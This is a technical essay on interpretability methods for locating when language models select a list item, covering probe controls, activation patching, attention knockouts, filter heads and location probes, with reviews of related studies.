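In all the Gemma prompts, the selected item is also the next token. A probe that outputs 7 may be detecting "the item at index 4 is 7" or "the next token will be 7". These can be different states, and the second could arise later. A task such as `nums[4] + 1` would help separate selecting the item from preparing the output, because the selected item is still 7 but the model has to print 8.

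The researcher could train the target probe on plain `nums[4]` prompts and apply it to prompts with the `+ 1`. If the item is 7 and the probe outputs 7 at layer 15 and 8 at layer 30, the model has selected the item first and prepared the output later. This test requires the model to use a similar code for digits in both tasks, and failure could just mean that it doesn't. Training one probe on the item and another on the output wouldn't work, because adding one only renames the classes (every 7 becomes an 8), so both probes would have the same accuracy at every layer.

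Varying the amount added avoids that assumption. Suppose the correct answer to the prompt is `(nums[4] + k) % 10`, where k is a random digit and `% 10` keeps only the last digit of the sum. If the item is 7 and k is 6, the output is 3. Over many prompts, each item goes with each output equally often, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. A linear probe that can read the item and k separately can't read the output either, for the same reason that it can't look up an item from the list and the index. Computing one digit therefore leaves probe accuracy for the other at about 10%, and each curve rises only when the model has computed that particular digit.

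A small model may not be able to index and add in one pass, though, and a comparison such as `nums[4] > 5` is probably easier. Its output is `True` or `False`, so a probe for the item would score only 20% if the last position held only the answer. Accuracy well above that, and above what the rest of the list could account for, would show that the model had singled out the digit before or alongside the comparison. The curve for the output is less useful here, because a linear probe can compute the comparison as soon as it can decode the digit.

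Zhang and colleagues include several other Python candidates in their benchmark. In nested indexing, such as `nums[nums[4]]`, the first item the model selects serves as the index for the second. But the small Qwen model almost always failed at this, so a probe can't show when it makes the first selection. Expressions such as `nums[1+3]` can instead help test whether the model computes a pointer. The output is still the selected item, but the index 4 no longer appears in the prompt. If a patch carries over a pointer to the fifth item, the model must have computed that pointer rather than just copied a token from the query.

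Wei and colleagues tried to separate content from output using questions about continents. For Kenya, the model had to answer with a noun (Africa), an adjective (African) or an arbitrary code defined in the prompt, such as "dax". They found the direction in the model's state that distinguishes one continent from another in noun questions, then shifted the state along it in the other two formats. If the direction represents the continent itself, the shift should change the answer in every format.

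The shift changed the adjectives in all three models, but it changed the codes in only one of the 11 cases where the model could use the code reliably. The direction therefore seems closer to the words "Africa" and "African" than to a continent in the abstract. However, the researchers intervened at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, 33 of 34 in Gemma and 28 of 28 in Llama, which left the model little or no computation to turn a continent into a code. Applying the same shift at the depth where the model first forms the content would be a fairer test. For lists, this is a reason to compare the item and output curves at every layer, not only near the end.

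Patching can also be combined with a query that changes the output. Suppose the last-position state from the plain `nums[4]` prompt, where the value is 7, is patched into a prompt with the list `[3,0,5,1,6,8]` and the query `nums[1] + 2`. The model outputs 2 if the state carries nothing decisive, and 8 if it carries a pointer to the fifth item, which is 6 in the new list. If the state carries the value 7, the output is 9 when later layers still add two and 7 when they no longer do. Provided that the model can answer `nums[1] + 2` without patching, the layer at which the patched output changes from 9 to 7 would mark the end of the stage in which the model treats the digit as an item to work with.

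## At which token should the probe read?

A probe at the final line break, like those in the Gemma experiment, can't show whether the model had already chosen the item or fetched its digit one or two tokens earlier. In the prompt that ends in `nums[4]`, the index is the 22nd token, the closing bracket is the 23rd and the line break is the 24th. The list comes before all three, so the vector at each of them can depend on both the list and the index.

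### A probe for every layer and token

Researchers can run a fuller test by training a separate target probe for each combination of token and layer. With 24 tokens and 35 layers, that makes 840 probes. Training them all requires no extra runs of the model, because one pass over each prompt produces all the vectors. Researchers usually plot the accuracies as a heatmap, with tokens along one axis and layers along the other.

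*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) applies such a grid to arithmetic problems, where each classifier chooses among 1,000 possible answers. Accuracy is high only at the final position, from layer 16 on, so probing that position alone would have missed little.

The result was different for multiple-choice questions. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) gave two models a question, four lettered options, and then the words "Answer: (". They trained probes to predict which option the model would choose. Probes at the line break after the last option succeeded in the middle layers, but accuracy at the tokens of "Answer: (" stayed low until later layers, then rose sharply. Probing only the last position would therefore have suggested that the model made its choice in a later layer than it did.

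The two places also held different things. Wong and colleagues shuffled the option letters, kept the options themselves in order and did not retrain the probes. At the line break, the probes still found the place of the winning option but no longer its letter. Near the answer, they found the letter and lost the place. (Overwriting the probe's directions at that line break barely changed the model's answer, so the earlier signal may not be the one in control.)

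For `nums[4]`, the columns to compare are the last three. If the probe can read the 7 at the bracket some layers earlier than at the line break, the model may have retrieved it at the bracket and then copied it to the line break. It may instead have retrieved it separately at each token, since nothing at the bracket indicates that a line break will follow.

An attention knockout, which prevents one position from attending to chosen tokens and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, can help identify which token to probe. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) uses it on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. When the question came last, cutting the answer position off from the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. When the question came first, the same cut had no effect, but cutting the answer position off from the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The losses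 are modest, partly because information can still travel through the tokens in between.

An experimenter working on `nums[4]` would therefore have to block the indirect routes as well. They could let the line break attend only to itself, the index, the bracket and the start marker, which is the same in every prompt. If the model still answers 7, then the digit, or enough of the list to find it, must have reached the index token or the bracket. If accuracy collapses, the model normally fetches the digit at the line break.

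Knockouts can also identify the heads that read an instruction. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) asked a model to list items in an image from right to left. Blocking 16 of the model's 1,152 heads from attending to that instruction made it revert to left-to-right order in 98.4% of cases. Blocking 16 random heads from the same layers did this in at most 1.6% of cases.

### The tokens before the query as a control

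As noted earlier, a token's vector can't depend on anything later in the prompt. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this down for prompts in which a passage follows a question and its answer options:

I(h_O ; C | Q, O) = 0

Here h_O stands for the vectors at the options, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable gives about another. For a given question Q and options O, the option vectors contain no information about the passage C. This restriction affects accuracy, which averaged 69.3% across 21 models with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. Copying option vectors from the passage-first arrangement into the passage-last one raised the latter's accuracy to 60.5%.

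In the Gemma prompts the query follows the list, so the vectors at the six items contain nothing about the index. As a control, the researcher labels each item's vector 1 if the prompt asks for that item and 0 if it doesn't. A probe trained to predict these labels must fail at every layer.

A probe that fails here can still be right 83.3% of the time by always answering "no", because only one item in six is the target. Wong and colleagues faced a similar imbalance, with one winning option in four. They used AUROC instead of accuracy and also checked how often the winning option got the highest score. With six list items, chance is 0.5 for AUROC and 16.7% for how often the target scores highest. With all 600 prompts, luck alone would rarely move the AUROC by more than about 0.03.

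A result away from chance would point to a mistake in the data. If the prompts query some positions in the list more often than others, the probe can use an item's position to predict its label. Labels also need to be assigned by position. If every copy of the answer's digit is labelled 1, a digit that occurs three times is more likely to be labelled 1, and the probe can detect the repetition from the vectors at later items.

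The AUROC can also fall below 0.5 if the researcher uses each list in six prompts and splits those prompts between the training and test data. An item has the same vector in all six prompts. When a test prompt asks for that item, every copy of it in the training data is labelled 0, whereas a distractor may have a training copy labelled 1. The probe then learns to rank targets below distractors.

Reading before the index also limits the target probe, which outputs a digit. There, it can do no better than guess the most common digit so far, so the accuracies calculated earlier as floors are the highest it can reach.

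| Tokens in the Gemma prompt | What their vectors can depend on | Highest possible target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 5, up to the opening bracket | Nothing that varies | 10% |
| Next 11, from the first digit to the last | The list so far | 25%, rising to 33.7% |
| Next 5, up to the second opening bracket | The whole list | 33.7% |
| Last 3: index, bracket, line break | The list and the index | 100% |

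Apart from sampling error, no classifier, however flexible, can exceed the first three limits. So in a full grid, 21 of the 24 columns are controls and only three can show selection. At the embeddings, target accuracy should be 25% at the six items and 10% everywhere else.

### How filter heads pick out an item

The fruit search studied by Sen Sharma and colleagues shows how a model can choose among items whose own vectors contain no sign of the choice. They call the attention heads responsible filter heads. The query vector that such a head computes at the end of the prompt encodes the criterion, and the key vector that it computes at each item encodes what the item is. Leaving aside normalisation and word order, its match score for item i is

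s_i = (q · k_i) / √d, with q = h_end W_Q and k_i = h_i W_K

where h_end and h_i are the residual streams at the end of the prompt and at the item, W_Q and W_K are the head's weight matrices, and d is the length of q. The score multiplies a fact about the question by a fact about the item, which a linear probe on a single vector can't do.

To test this in Llama-70B, the researchers used pairs of prompts with different lists and different criteria. For example, the first prompt might ask for the fruit in one list, and the second for the vehicle in another list that also contains a fruit. They recorded the filter heads' query vectors at the end of the first prompt and inserted them into the same heads during the second. The keys still came from the second list. If the query vectors encode the criterion, the model should name the second list's fruit instead of its vehicle. That item always differed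 from the correct answers to both prompts, so a model that copied the first answer would fail.

Patching one head at a time had too little effect, apparently because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore ran an optimisation procedure on 1,024 examples to choose a set of heads, with a penalty to keep the set small. It selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, most of them between layers 28 and 39 of 80.

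"Causality" here means the share of cases in which the patched model ranks the expected item first. The 86% reported earlier for object categories is a causality of 0.863. Causality was still 0.80 when the first list contained no fruit, so the query vectors don't just carry over something resembling the first answer.

The model also depends on these heads. The researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so its baseline accuracy was 100%. When they allowed these heads to attend only to the start marker from the last token, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about what guessing among five items would give. Disabling 79 random heads left accuracy at 99.6%.

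In a further experiment, the researchers inserted the query vectors and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then ranked the unrelated item first in 78.3% of cases. The heads therefore select whichever item has the fruit's key.

The heads fail on rhymes, with a causality of 0.041 on the same scale. The model had answered those rhyme prompts correctly, so it must find rhymes in some other way. The researchers had located the 79 heads using object categories, and a search using rhymes might find a different set. Tasks with other kinds of output also need separate treatment. Disabling the heads found for "is there a kitchen appliance in the list?" left the model at 98.6%.

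Before the filter heads act, there may therefore be no single vector that reveals the choice. The end of the prompt contains the criterion and the items contain their categories, so a target probe at the end can read the result only after the heads have combined the two. It is less certain what the heads write there. Transplanting their output into a prompt with a new list made both the originally chosen item and the item at the same place in the new list more likely, so the heads may pass on both a value and a pointer.

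The search may begin just before the last token. The prompts end in "Answer:", and at "Answer" the model has no access to the colon that follows. The researchers therefore patched both tokens in their main tests. Patching only the colon changed the result from 0.863 to 0.819 for object categories and from 0.836 to 0.842 for professions. The search seems to depend little on the earlier token, but it is unclear whether this also holds for a bracket followed by a line break.

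### When the question comes before the list

If the question comes before the list, the item tokens are no longer a control, because the model can then put the flag described earlier on each matching item.

This change can't be detected from the model's answers, because Llama-70B found the right object in 99.3% of prompts whether the question came first or last. But when both prompts put the question first, the causality of the filter heads dropped almost to zero. When Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiments in Gemma-27B, it fell from 0.824 to 0.055.

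They removed the marks by replacing each item's vectors with vectors for the same word from a neutral text without a question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first but stayed at 96.1% when it came last, which also shows that the replacement itself does little damage.

Their most decisive experiment plants the mark on a different item. Take the list "peach, bus, piano, pen" and a prompt that asks for the vehicle. The researchers would make two changes:

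- At the last two tokens, they copy in the residual stream of one layer from a prompt that asks for the fruit in the same list.
- At every layer, they replace the piano's vectors with those from a prompt that asks for a musical instrument. The other items get vectors from prompts that ask for something they are not.

Now only the piano has a mark, although one prompt asked for a vehicle and the other for a fruit. When the first change was made in the early or middle layers, the model consistently preferred the marked item, the piano. When it was made in late layers, the copied vectors already contained the final decision, so the model gave the other prompt's answer, the peach. When the question came after the list, planting the mark made almost no difference.

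The results of Wong and colleagues fit this account, since their prompts also begin with the question. They trained a probe at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. After training on school science questions, the probe perfectly separated chosen from rejected options in a simple colour task, in layers 12 to 27 of the Llama model and 20 to 35 of the Qwen model. The colour task is easy because the right option repeats a word from the question, but the probe's success doesn't come only from detecting repetition, since word overlap is a poor guide in the science questions it was trained on.

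When the question comes before the list, the probe should read at the items as well as at the end of the prompt. For an item of several tokens, the natural choice is the last token or the separator after it, because no earlier vector can depend on the whole item. The end of the prompt is still worth reading because the filter heads remain active. In Llama-70B, query vectors from question-first prompts still had a causality of 0.398 when inserted into question-last prompts.

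We can compare the two orders with Python prompts. A prompt could begin with `i = 4`, then give the list, and end with `nums[i]`. The probe for "is this the target?" would be the same as in the control above, but now it could succeed. A linear probe couldn't do the comparison itself, because checking an item's position against the requested index takes a multiplication, as looking up the item does. An AUROC well above 0.5 with the index first and at 0.5 with the index last would be good evidence that the model marks items by number as well as by meaning.

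### A probe without training

Filter heads also supply a ready-made probe. To classify an object, Sen Sharma and colleagues collect one query vector for each class from prompts such as "find the animal" and "find the vehicle". They then choose the class whose query best matches the object's key:

class = argmax_c (q_c · W_K h)

where h is the object's vector and W_K belongs to a single filter head in layer 35, the one with the largest individual effect. They tested this on 238 objects from 16 classes at every layer and report strong accuracy. Their comparison was with a simpler method that uses the model's own output vectors for the class names, not with a trained probe.

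The result is still a linear probe, with weights W_K q_c for class c (W_K transposed as needed) and no constant term. A trained probe for 16 classes on Llama-70B, whose residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide, would have about 131,000 weights to fit to at most 238 objects. It could easily memorise them, so its accuracy would need the controls described earlier. The training-free probe fits nothing to the labels, although the researchers used the same kind of objects to choose the head.

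With enough data, a trained probe approaches the best accuracy that any linear readout can reach. The training-free probe instead measures what one particular head would extract, which is closer to what the model does with the vector. A low score from the training-free probe is harder to interpret, because the information may lie in directions the head doesn't read, or the head's weights may not suit that layer.

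### What carries over to `nums[4]`

All the filter-head experiments tested selection by meaning, and none used numeric indices. The nearest tasks were "the first building in the list" and "the last animal in the list", which combine meaning with order. The model also relied on its filter heads for these tasks, since disabling them cut accuracy to 13.1% and 9.2%. But the query vectors from these two tasks worked poorly in other tasks, perhaps because they mix the criterion with the instruction to take the first or last match.

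There is also some evidence that the heads' query vectors carry information about order. When patching failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same position as the first prompt's answer. The researchers treated this as contamination and averaged the query vectors over versions of the first prompt with the answer in different positions, which raised causality by 7 to 10 points. In a study of list indexing, this information about order would be the signal of interest.

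The same search for heads would work with the pairs of `nums` prompts proposed earlier for patching. If it found a small set of heads, we could read the choice directly from their match scores for the six items, without a trained classifier. The training-free formula would need to include the position-dependent rotation that Llama and Gemma apply to query and key vectors to encode word order. Leaving out this rotation does little harm when the model searches for a fruit, but retrieval by index may depend on it.

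A researcher could compute these scores separately at the index token, the bracket and the line break. The token and layer where the fifth item first scores highest would show where the lookup begins, before there is any digit for a target probe to read.

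## Can a model locate the right item and still answer wrongly?

Most of the experiments so far used prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose Gemma answers `nums[4]` with 9, which is next to the correct item, 7. Its attention may have gone to the wrong item, or to the right one before a later step failed. If the model found the right item but never converted the result into a digit, a target probe would miss the successful search. A probe trained to output the target's location can detect it, provided the prompt doesn't already state the location.

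### A probe for the target's location

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, trained location probes on two kinds of long prompt. One kind lists 100 key-value pairs and ends with a question about the value of one key. Every key and value is a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, written with hyphens. The other kind contains 30 documents and a question whose answer is in only one of them. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-7b-it, an older relative of the Gemma model in the list experiment.

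The researchers put the target at 11 positions. For the pairs, these were the first, tenth, twentieth and so on up to the hundredth, and for the documents, the first, third, sixth and so on up to the thirtieth. They used 10,000 prompts for each position, or 110,000 per task. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the target's position from the last token's vector. They tested on pairs and documents that weren't in the training prompts, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Random guessing would be right one time in eleven, or about 9%.

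The key-value prompt gives only a key, whereas `nums[4]` states the target's place. Finding the target's place requires comparing that key with the keys in the list, which a linear probe can't do for the same reason that it can't look up an item. Probe accuracy far above 9% is therefore evidence that the model has done the search.

For the key-value pairs, there was always a layer whose probe found the place almost perfectly. According to Lu and colleagues, this was true even for prompts where the model gave a wrong value or replied that the key wasn't there. In Llama, the probes reached perfect accuracy by layer 13 of 32, and targets in the middle of the list took more layers than others. (The Gemma list experiment also has its jump at layer 13, but one probe reads a place and the other a digit, so the match is probably a coincidence.)

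For the documents, the best probe was again more accurate than the model's own answers at all 11 positions. When the target was in the middle, probe accuracy fell after its peak. The first version of the paper explained this drop as a shift from locating documents to producing language, but the later version omits that explanation.

The researchers call the gap between probe and answer "know but don't tell". They also found that the later the layer at which the probe's accuracy peaked for an item's position, the less accurately the model answered for that position (p < 0.00005).

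### How much does the gap show?

The published comparison is between averages, so the probe and the model might succeed on different prompts. If the probe is right on a share P of the prompts and the model on a share G, the probe must be right on at least

(P − G) / (1 − G)

of the prompts that the model gets wrong. Lu and colleagues plot the answer accuracies as curves and don't state the values, so the numbers here are only an illustration. With P at 99% and G at 70%, the probe finds the right place in at least 97% of the model's errors. With P at 80% and G at 60%, the guaranteed share is only 50%. The near-perfect probes for key-value pairs therefore support the claim well, while for documents it depends on how high the peak is at each place.

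The probe also only had to choose among 11 places, while the model had to copy 32 hexadecimal digits without a mistake. If the model copied each digit correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole value right only 72% of the time. Real tokenizers combine several digits into one token, so copying takes fewer steps, but a model that always found the right place could still output many wrong values. In the document task, the model has to extract the answer and put it into words. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that locating a document is distinct from being able to cite from it, and that a model may have the location but fail to turn it into a coherent answer.

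The probe also had an easier search task than the model. The tested places in the key-value list are about ten pairs apart, so the probe did not have to distinguish the 50th pair from the 51st. If the vector located the target only to within three or four places, the probe would still be right, but the model could easily copy a neighbour's value. The vectors could realistically be this imprecise. When the researchers projected Llama's vectors for the document prompts onto two dimensions, those from the middle layers lay along a path in the order of the target's place, so adjacent places probably have similar codes. The positional pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied were also imprecise in the middle of a list. A stricter probe would have a class for every place, as the one in *Shifting Mechanisms* does for its 20 boxes. The model's wrong answers are also evidence, because an imprecise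 pointer should often produce the value of a nearby pair.

The link between late peaks and low accuracy is a correlation across positions. Each point in the plot represents one position in prompts of one length, from 30 to 50 documents, and the researchers dropped positions where the probe's accuracy stayed at or below 60%. That leaves at most 55 points. Positions in the middle of a long prompt could have both late peaks and poor answers because the model attends to them weakly, even if the delay itself causes no errors. The significance test also treats neighbouring positions as independent, which they probably aren't. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results matters less with so many prompts. To test whether locating the target late leads to errors, a researcher could record the first layer at which the probe is right on each prompt, then compare correct and wrong answers for targets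 at the same position.

Lu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to 1,000 document prompts. From layer 20, the probability of the correct answer's first token varied with the target's position, while most location probes peaked around layer 18. This fits the idea that the target's position still affects the answer after probes can read its location. But the plotted probabilities are only about 0.0001, which is very low for a model that often answers correctly. The procedure as described omits the final normalisation, and the model may also begin its answers with other words, so this evidence is weak.

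### Later studies of location

Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) report a partial replication in *Mixing Matters*. They moved one relevant document through each position in a ten-document prompt and compared a transformer with two state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending back to it. The transformer was 5.2 percentage points more accurate with the document at the start than in the middle. The state-space models had no such advantage (−0.1 and −1.8 points), though all three models did better with the document at the end.

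A linear probe could classify the document's position as near an edge or in the middle, and it did better than a shuffled-label control in both model families. Position can therefore be decoded both in models that favour the beginning and in models that don't, so being decodable doesn't by itself explain the position bias. Behera and colleagues caution that their probe doesn't show that the model stores or uses the answer's content. The probe also has only two classes, so it measures position more coarsely than the 11-position probes.

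Researchers can sometimes check location without a probe by having the model cite its evidence. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on questions about long visual documents. Adding other pages to a prompt that contained all the relevant ones lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 19.9. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost 1.9 to 4.2 points. In 87% of the two Gemini models' errors with all the evidence present, the model cited the correct page but extracted the wrong value.

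Models also sometimes fail to locate the evidence. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) automatically sorts wrong answers by type. On a controlled benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B failed to locate the evidence in 36% of cases when it had the full text and in none when it had only the relevant passages. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, models with the full text failed this way in only 0.5% to 1.5% of cases. The stage that fails therefore depends heavily on the task, and the result with random identifiers may not hold for other lists.

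### The right value behind a wrong answer

A better test of "know but don't tell" would use short answers and probe for the value itself. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) has a suitable task, a dictionary of eight pairs such as `mango=wood` in which every key and value is a single token. The model produces the whole answer in one step, so errors can't come from miscopying a long string.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) probed for short values in prompts that the model answered wrongly. In their dialogues, a person changes a preference several times and the model has to give the latest one. In one example, the person prefers visual learning, later prefers reading, and then mentions that "visual" is no longer current, but Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". When a prompt keeps changing a variable, most wrong answers are old values of that variable. In a simpler test of this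 kind, they made up 331 of 333 wrong answers.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the final-layer vector at the answer position to identify the current value among 21 candidates. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, that probability was between 3.2% and 6.4%. The model also applies a linear map to this vector to compute its output, so the probe and the model gave different answers from the same vector.

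Shuffled labels give too low a baseline here, as they do for lists. Suppose the dialogue contains two old values besides the current one. A probe that could read all three but couldn't distinguish the current one would give it a probability of 33%, or 50% if the probe had learned to rule out the value the model was about to output. The measured probabilities are well above both. A stricter control would train the same probe to predict an old value that the model didn't output, much like the next-item probe for lists.

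The failure seems to lie in choosing between the old values and the current one. In Qwen, the old values' share of the attention was 19.4 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, after adjusting for prompt length. Guo and colleagues corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors in Llama-3.1-8B and 407 of 455 in Gemma-2-9B by shifting attention from the old values to the current one, adjusting the strength of the shift to each prompt. A fixed strength corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. The method is more useful for diagnosing errors than for repairing them, because a separate program had to identify the current value first.

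*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) reports a related result in models that store associations in a recurrent memory. The 13 trained models it examines answered only about 3% to 14% of key-value queries correctly. A linear readout of their memory recovered 52.3% of the values when given the right key and 5.2% when given the key of another pair from the same sequence, so its success depended on the key and not just on which values were prominent in memory. The models had stored about half of the associations but had not learned to retrieve them.

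### Failures on short lists

Gemma makes few errors in forward indexing. At an error rate of 3%, a researcher would need more than 3,300 prompts to collect 100 wrong answers. Gemma makes errors much more often on backward queries, even in short lists.

*The Position Curse* (Zhang et al.) reports that models have trouble retrieving an item by its position from the end of a list. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list such as X, V, Z, Y. It was wrong most of the time when asked to repeat the second-to-last branch of a Python snippet with two branches, where the correct answer is the first branch. On lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B was about five times as accurate counting from the start as from the end. The 2B version scored 22.9% from the start and 5.8% from the end, which is close to the 5% expected from guessing.

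When asked for the length of these lists, the 4B model was right 96% of the time and the 9B model was always right. To count back n places in a list of L items, a model has to find item L − n + 1. Zhang and colleagues speculate that this subtraction is the obstacle because the model tags each item with its number from the start as it reads the list. It could then answer a forward query by looking up a tag, but would have to calculate the position for a backward query. The models' success at counting doesn't prove that they have the length available during a backward query, since they may work it out only when asked.

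With up to 256 tokens of intermediate reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 63% to 94%, mostly because it got better at backward retrieval. The 2B and 4B models improved little or got slightly worse.

Training on positional queries also helps. Zhang and colleagues generated about 70,000 examples from lists, code and ordinary text. Most of the generated queries required counting backward or counting from another item. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and tested it on PyIndex, a set of Python list expressions excluded from the training data.

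| Type of expression | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, `xs[k]` | 93% | 99% |
| Backward, `xs[-k]` | 17% | 71% |
| Chained, such as `sorted(xs)[k]` | 23% | 72% |
| Arithmetic in the index, such as `xs[a+b]` | 22% | 68% |
| Nested, `xs[xs[k]]` | 6% | 44% |
| Average | 32.2% | 70.8% |

The paper gives 20 examples per type, but 20 answers scored once can only produce multiples of 5%, which figures such as 93% and 71% are not. The percentages may be averages over repeated runs, which would reduce random variation in the answers but wouldn't make the 20 expressions more representative. The rise from 93% to 99% could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 17% to 71% is too large for that. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the average only to 36.2%, but this run was much shorter and used different settings, so the two methods can't be compared cleanly.

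### What probes could reveal about a wrong `nums[-2]`

Qwen3.5-4B's answers to backward queries on lists of ten letters clustered at a few places, regardless of which place the prompt asked for. If the model had ignored the word "last" and counted from the start, its answers would still have varied with the number in the query. The clusters look more like default answers, but they don't show whether the model formed a correct pointer that something else then outweighed.

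It might seem natural to train a location probe on backward prompts, but this would be misleading. In lists of fixed length, the place is just another name for the query, so `nums[-2]` with six items always means the fifth. Varying the length doesn't solve the problem. A linear probe could use the score

score(i) = 2i·(L − n + 1) − i²

which is highest at i = L − n + 1. For each place i, the score is a sum of a part that depends on L, a part that depends on n and a constant. A linear probe can therefore do the subtraction itself once L and n are both readable, even if the model never does. The restriction to linear probes, which prevents the probe from looking up an item, offers no protection here.

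A probe trained only on forward queries can't have learned to convert a negative index by subtracting from the list's length. If it outputs the fifth place for `nums[-2]` in a six-item list, the model has probably converted the query into the same pointer it uses for `nums[4]`. If it outputs the third place, the model may have ignored the minus sign and formed a pointer to index 2, or the probe may just be reading the digit 2 from the query.

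The patching test for list indexing avoids this problem because it shows which place in the list the later layers act on. Suppose one prompt has `[2,8,1,9,7,4]` and `nums[-2]`, where the right answer is 7, and we copy the state at its last token into a prompt with `[3,0,5,1,6,8,9]` and `nums[1]`. The second list has seven items so that "fifth" and "second from the end" lead to different digits. An output of 6 would mean that the state carries a pointer to the fifth item, and an output of 8 would mean that it still carries the query as "second from the end". An output of 5 would indicate a pointer to index 2. If the state already holds the first prompt's correct value, the output is 7. If it carries nothing that determines the answer, the output is 0, which is the correct answer to the second prompt.

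The remaining step is to compare this pointer with the digits that probes can read. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) has a useful design for this, training one probe to output the correct option and another to output the option the model chooses. Both kinds of probe succeed, the second often with more than 90% accuracy, and their outputs differ when the model is wrong. For lists, the first would be the target probe and the second an answer probe. Because the six digits in each list are all different, every wrong answer from the list also identifies a single place in it.

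| What went wrong | Place carried over by patching | Digit that the probes read on errors |
|---|---|---|
| The pointer was wrong | Another place, the same one that the answer comes from | The digit at the wrong place |
| The pointer was right but copying failed | The right place | The target stays hard to read at every layer |
| The right value arrived but lost out | The right place at first | The target in middle layers, the wrong answer near the end |
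| The model selected nothing | No consistent place | The target is no easier to read than other items |

The probes need a separate baseline for errors, because the 16.7% floor for lists of different digits applies only across all prompts. On errors alone, a probe with information about the list but not the target could reach 20% by never choosing the digit the model is about to output, and would score 0% by always choosing it. Researchers should also classify each error separately, because a mixture of wrong pointers and failed copying could produce the same average as a model that selects nothing.

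Running the test on Qwen3.5-4B before and after fine-tuning would show which step the training fixed. If the original model already represents the correct position for most backward queries, LoRA mainly improved how the model copies the item from that position. If the correct position appears only after training, the model has learned to compute it, as Zhang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

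## Does the model use what the probe reads?

In Gemma, a probe at the last position can read the first digit of the list at almost every depth, even when the prompt asks for `nums[4]` and the first digit is irrelevant. So a digit can be readable without contributing to the answer, and the same may be true of the 7 that becomes readable at layer 13.

Let F be the part of the model after some layer. F computes scores for the next token from the vector h at the last position and the vectors at earlier positions. A digit is linearly decodable from h if h varies with it in a consistent direction. The model uses the digit there if changing only that part of h changes F's output. Training a probe never involves F, so to test whether the model uses the digit, researchers have to alter h and run F.

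High probe accuracy at every layer gives no indication of where to intervene. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), the accuracy of a probe on the full state of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, was saturated at every layer, but interventions along one direction had their largest effect at layer 5.

### Adding, removing and replacing

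Steering adds a direction d to the vector, with a strength α:

h ← h + αd

Suppose d is the direction from "the answer is 7" to "the answer is 3". If adding d to the model's activations makes it output 3, the later layers respond to this direction. They may still not depend on it in an ordinary run, since an unusually large change to the activations can have effects that no real prompt produces. Close to the output, adding d may also change the answer simply by raising the score of the token 3.

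The probe's weights are a questionable choice for d. Suppose the first number in the vector is s + n and the second is n, where s is 1 or −1 depending on the answer and n is unrelated variation. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when the answer changes, the average vector changes only in its first number. Adding the probe's weights would therefore also change the second number, which doesn't depend on the answer.

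*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested for this problem in a probe for true and false statements. The researchers split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. When they switched off features chosen partly for how active they were, the model's behaviour changed in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for the features best aligned with the probe.

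Removal takes the information out and checks whether performance suffers. A digit probe compares ten scores, and the differences between its ten rows of weights span at most nine directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them, the operation is

h ← h − UUᵀh

After researchers remove the directions a probe reads from the model's activations, that probe gives the same answer for every prompt. A newly trained probe may still find the digit in other directions, so researchers can repeat the procedure until linear probes fail. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2021) used removal to test whether the language model BERT needs properties such as part of speech to predict words. It found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the property for its predictions.

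If the experimenter removes the digit for `nums[4]` at layer 13 and the model still answers 7, a later layer may have fetched the digit from the list again. Removing the digit at the final layer would necessarily destroy the answer, because the output step reads the digit linearly from that layer's vector. The informative test is to remove the digit in a middle layer and, in later layers, stop the last position from attending to earlier tokens. The experimenter should first check that the model still answers correctly when only the attention is blocked.

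Patching the whole vector keeps it realistic, and the researcher doesn't need to know the right direction. But it moves the index, the digit and everything else at once, so a change in the output doesn't show which part caused it unless the parts lead to different outputs, as in the two-list design described earlier.

### A readable signal that the model could do without

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared removal with other interventions on a simple retrieval task. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on nested brackets, such as `([{}])`. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unclosed bracket. Probes could decode each position's nesting depth and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure.

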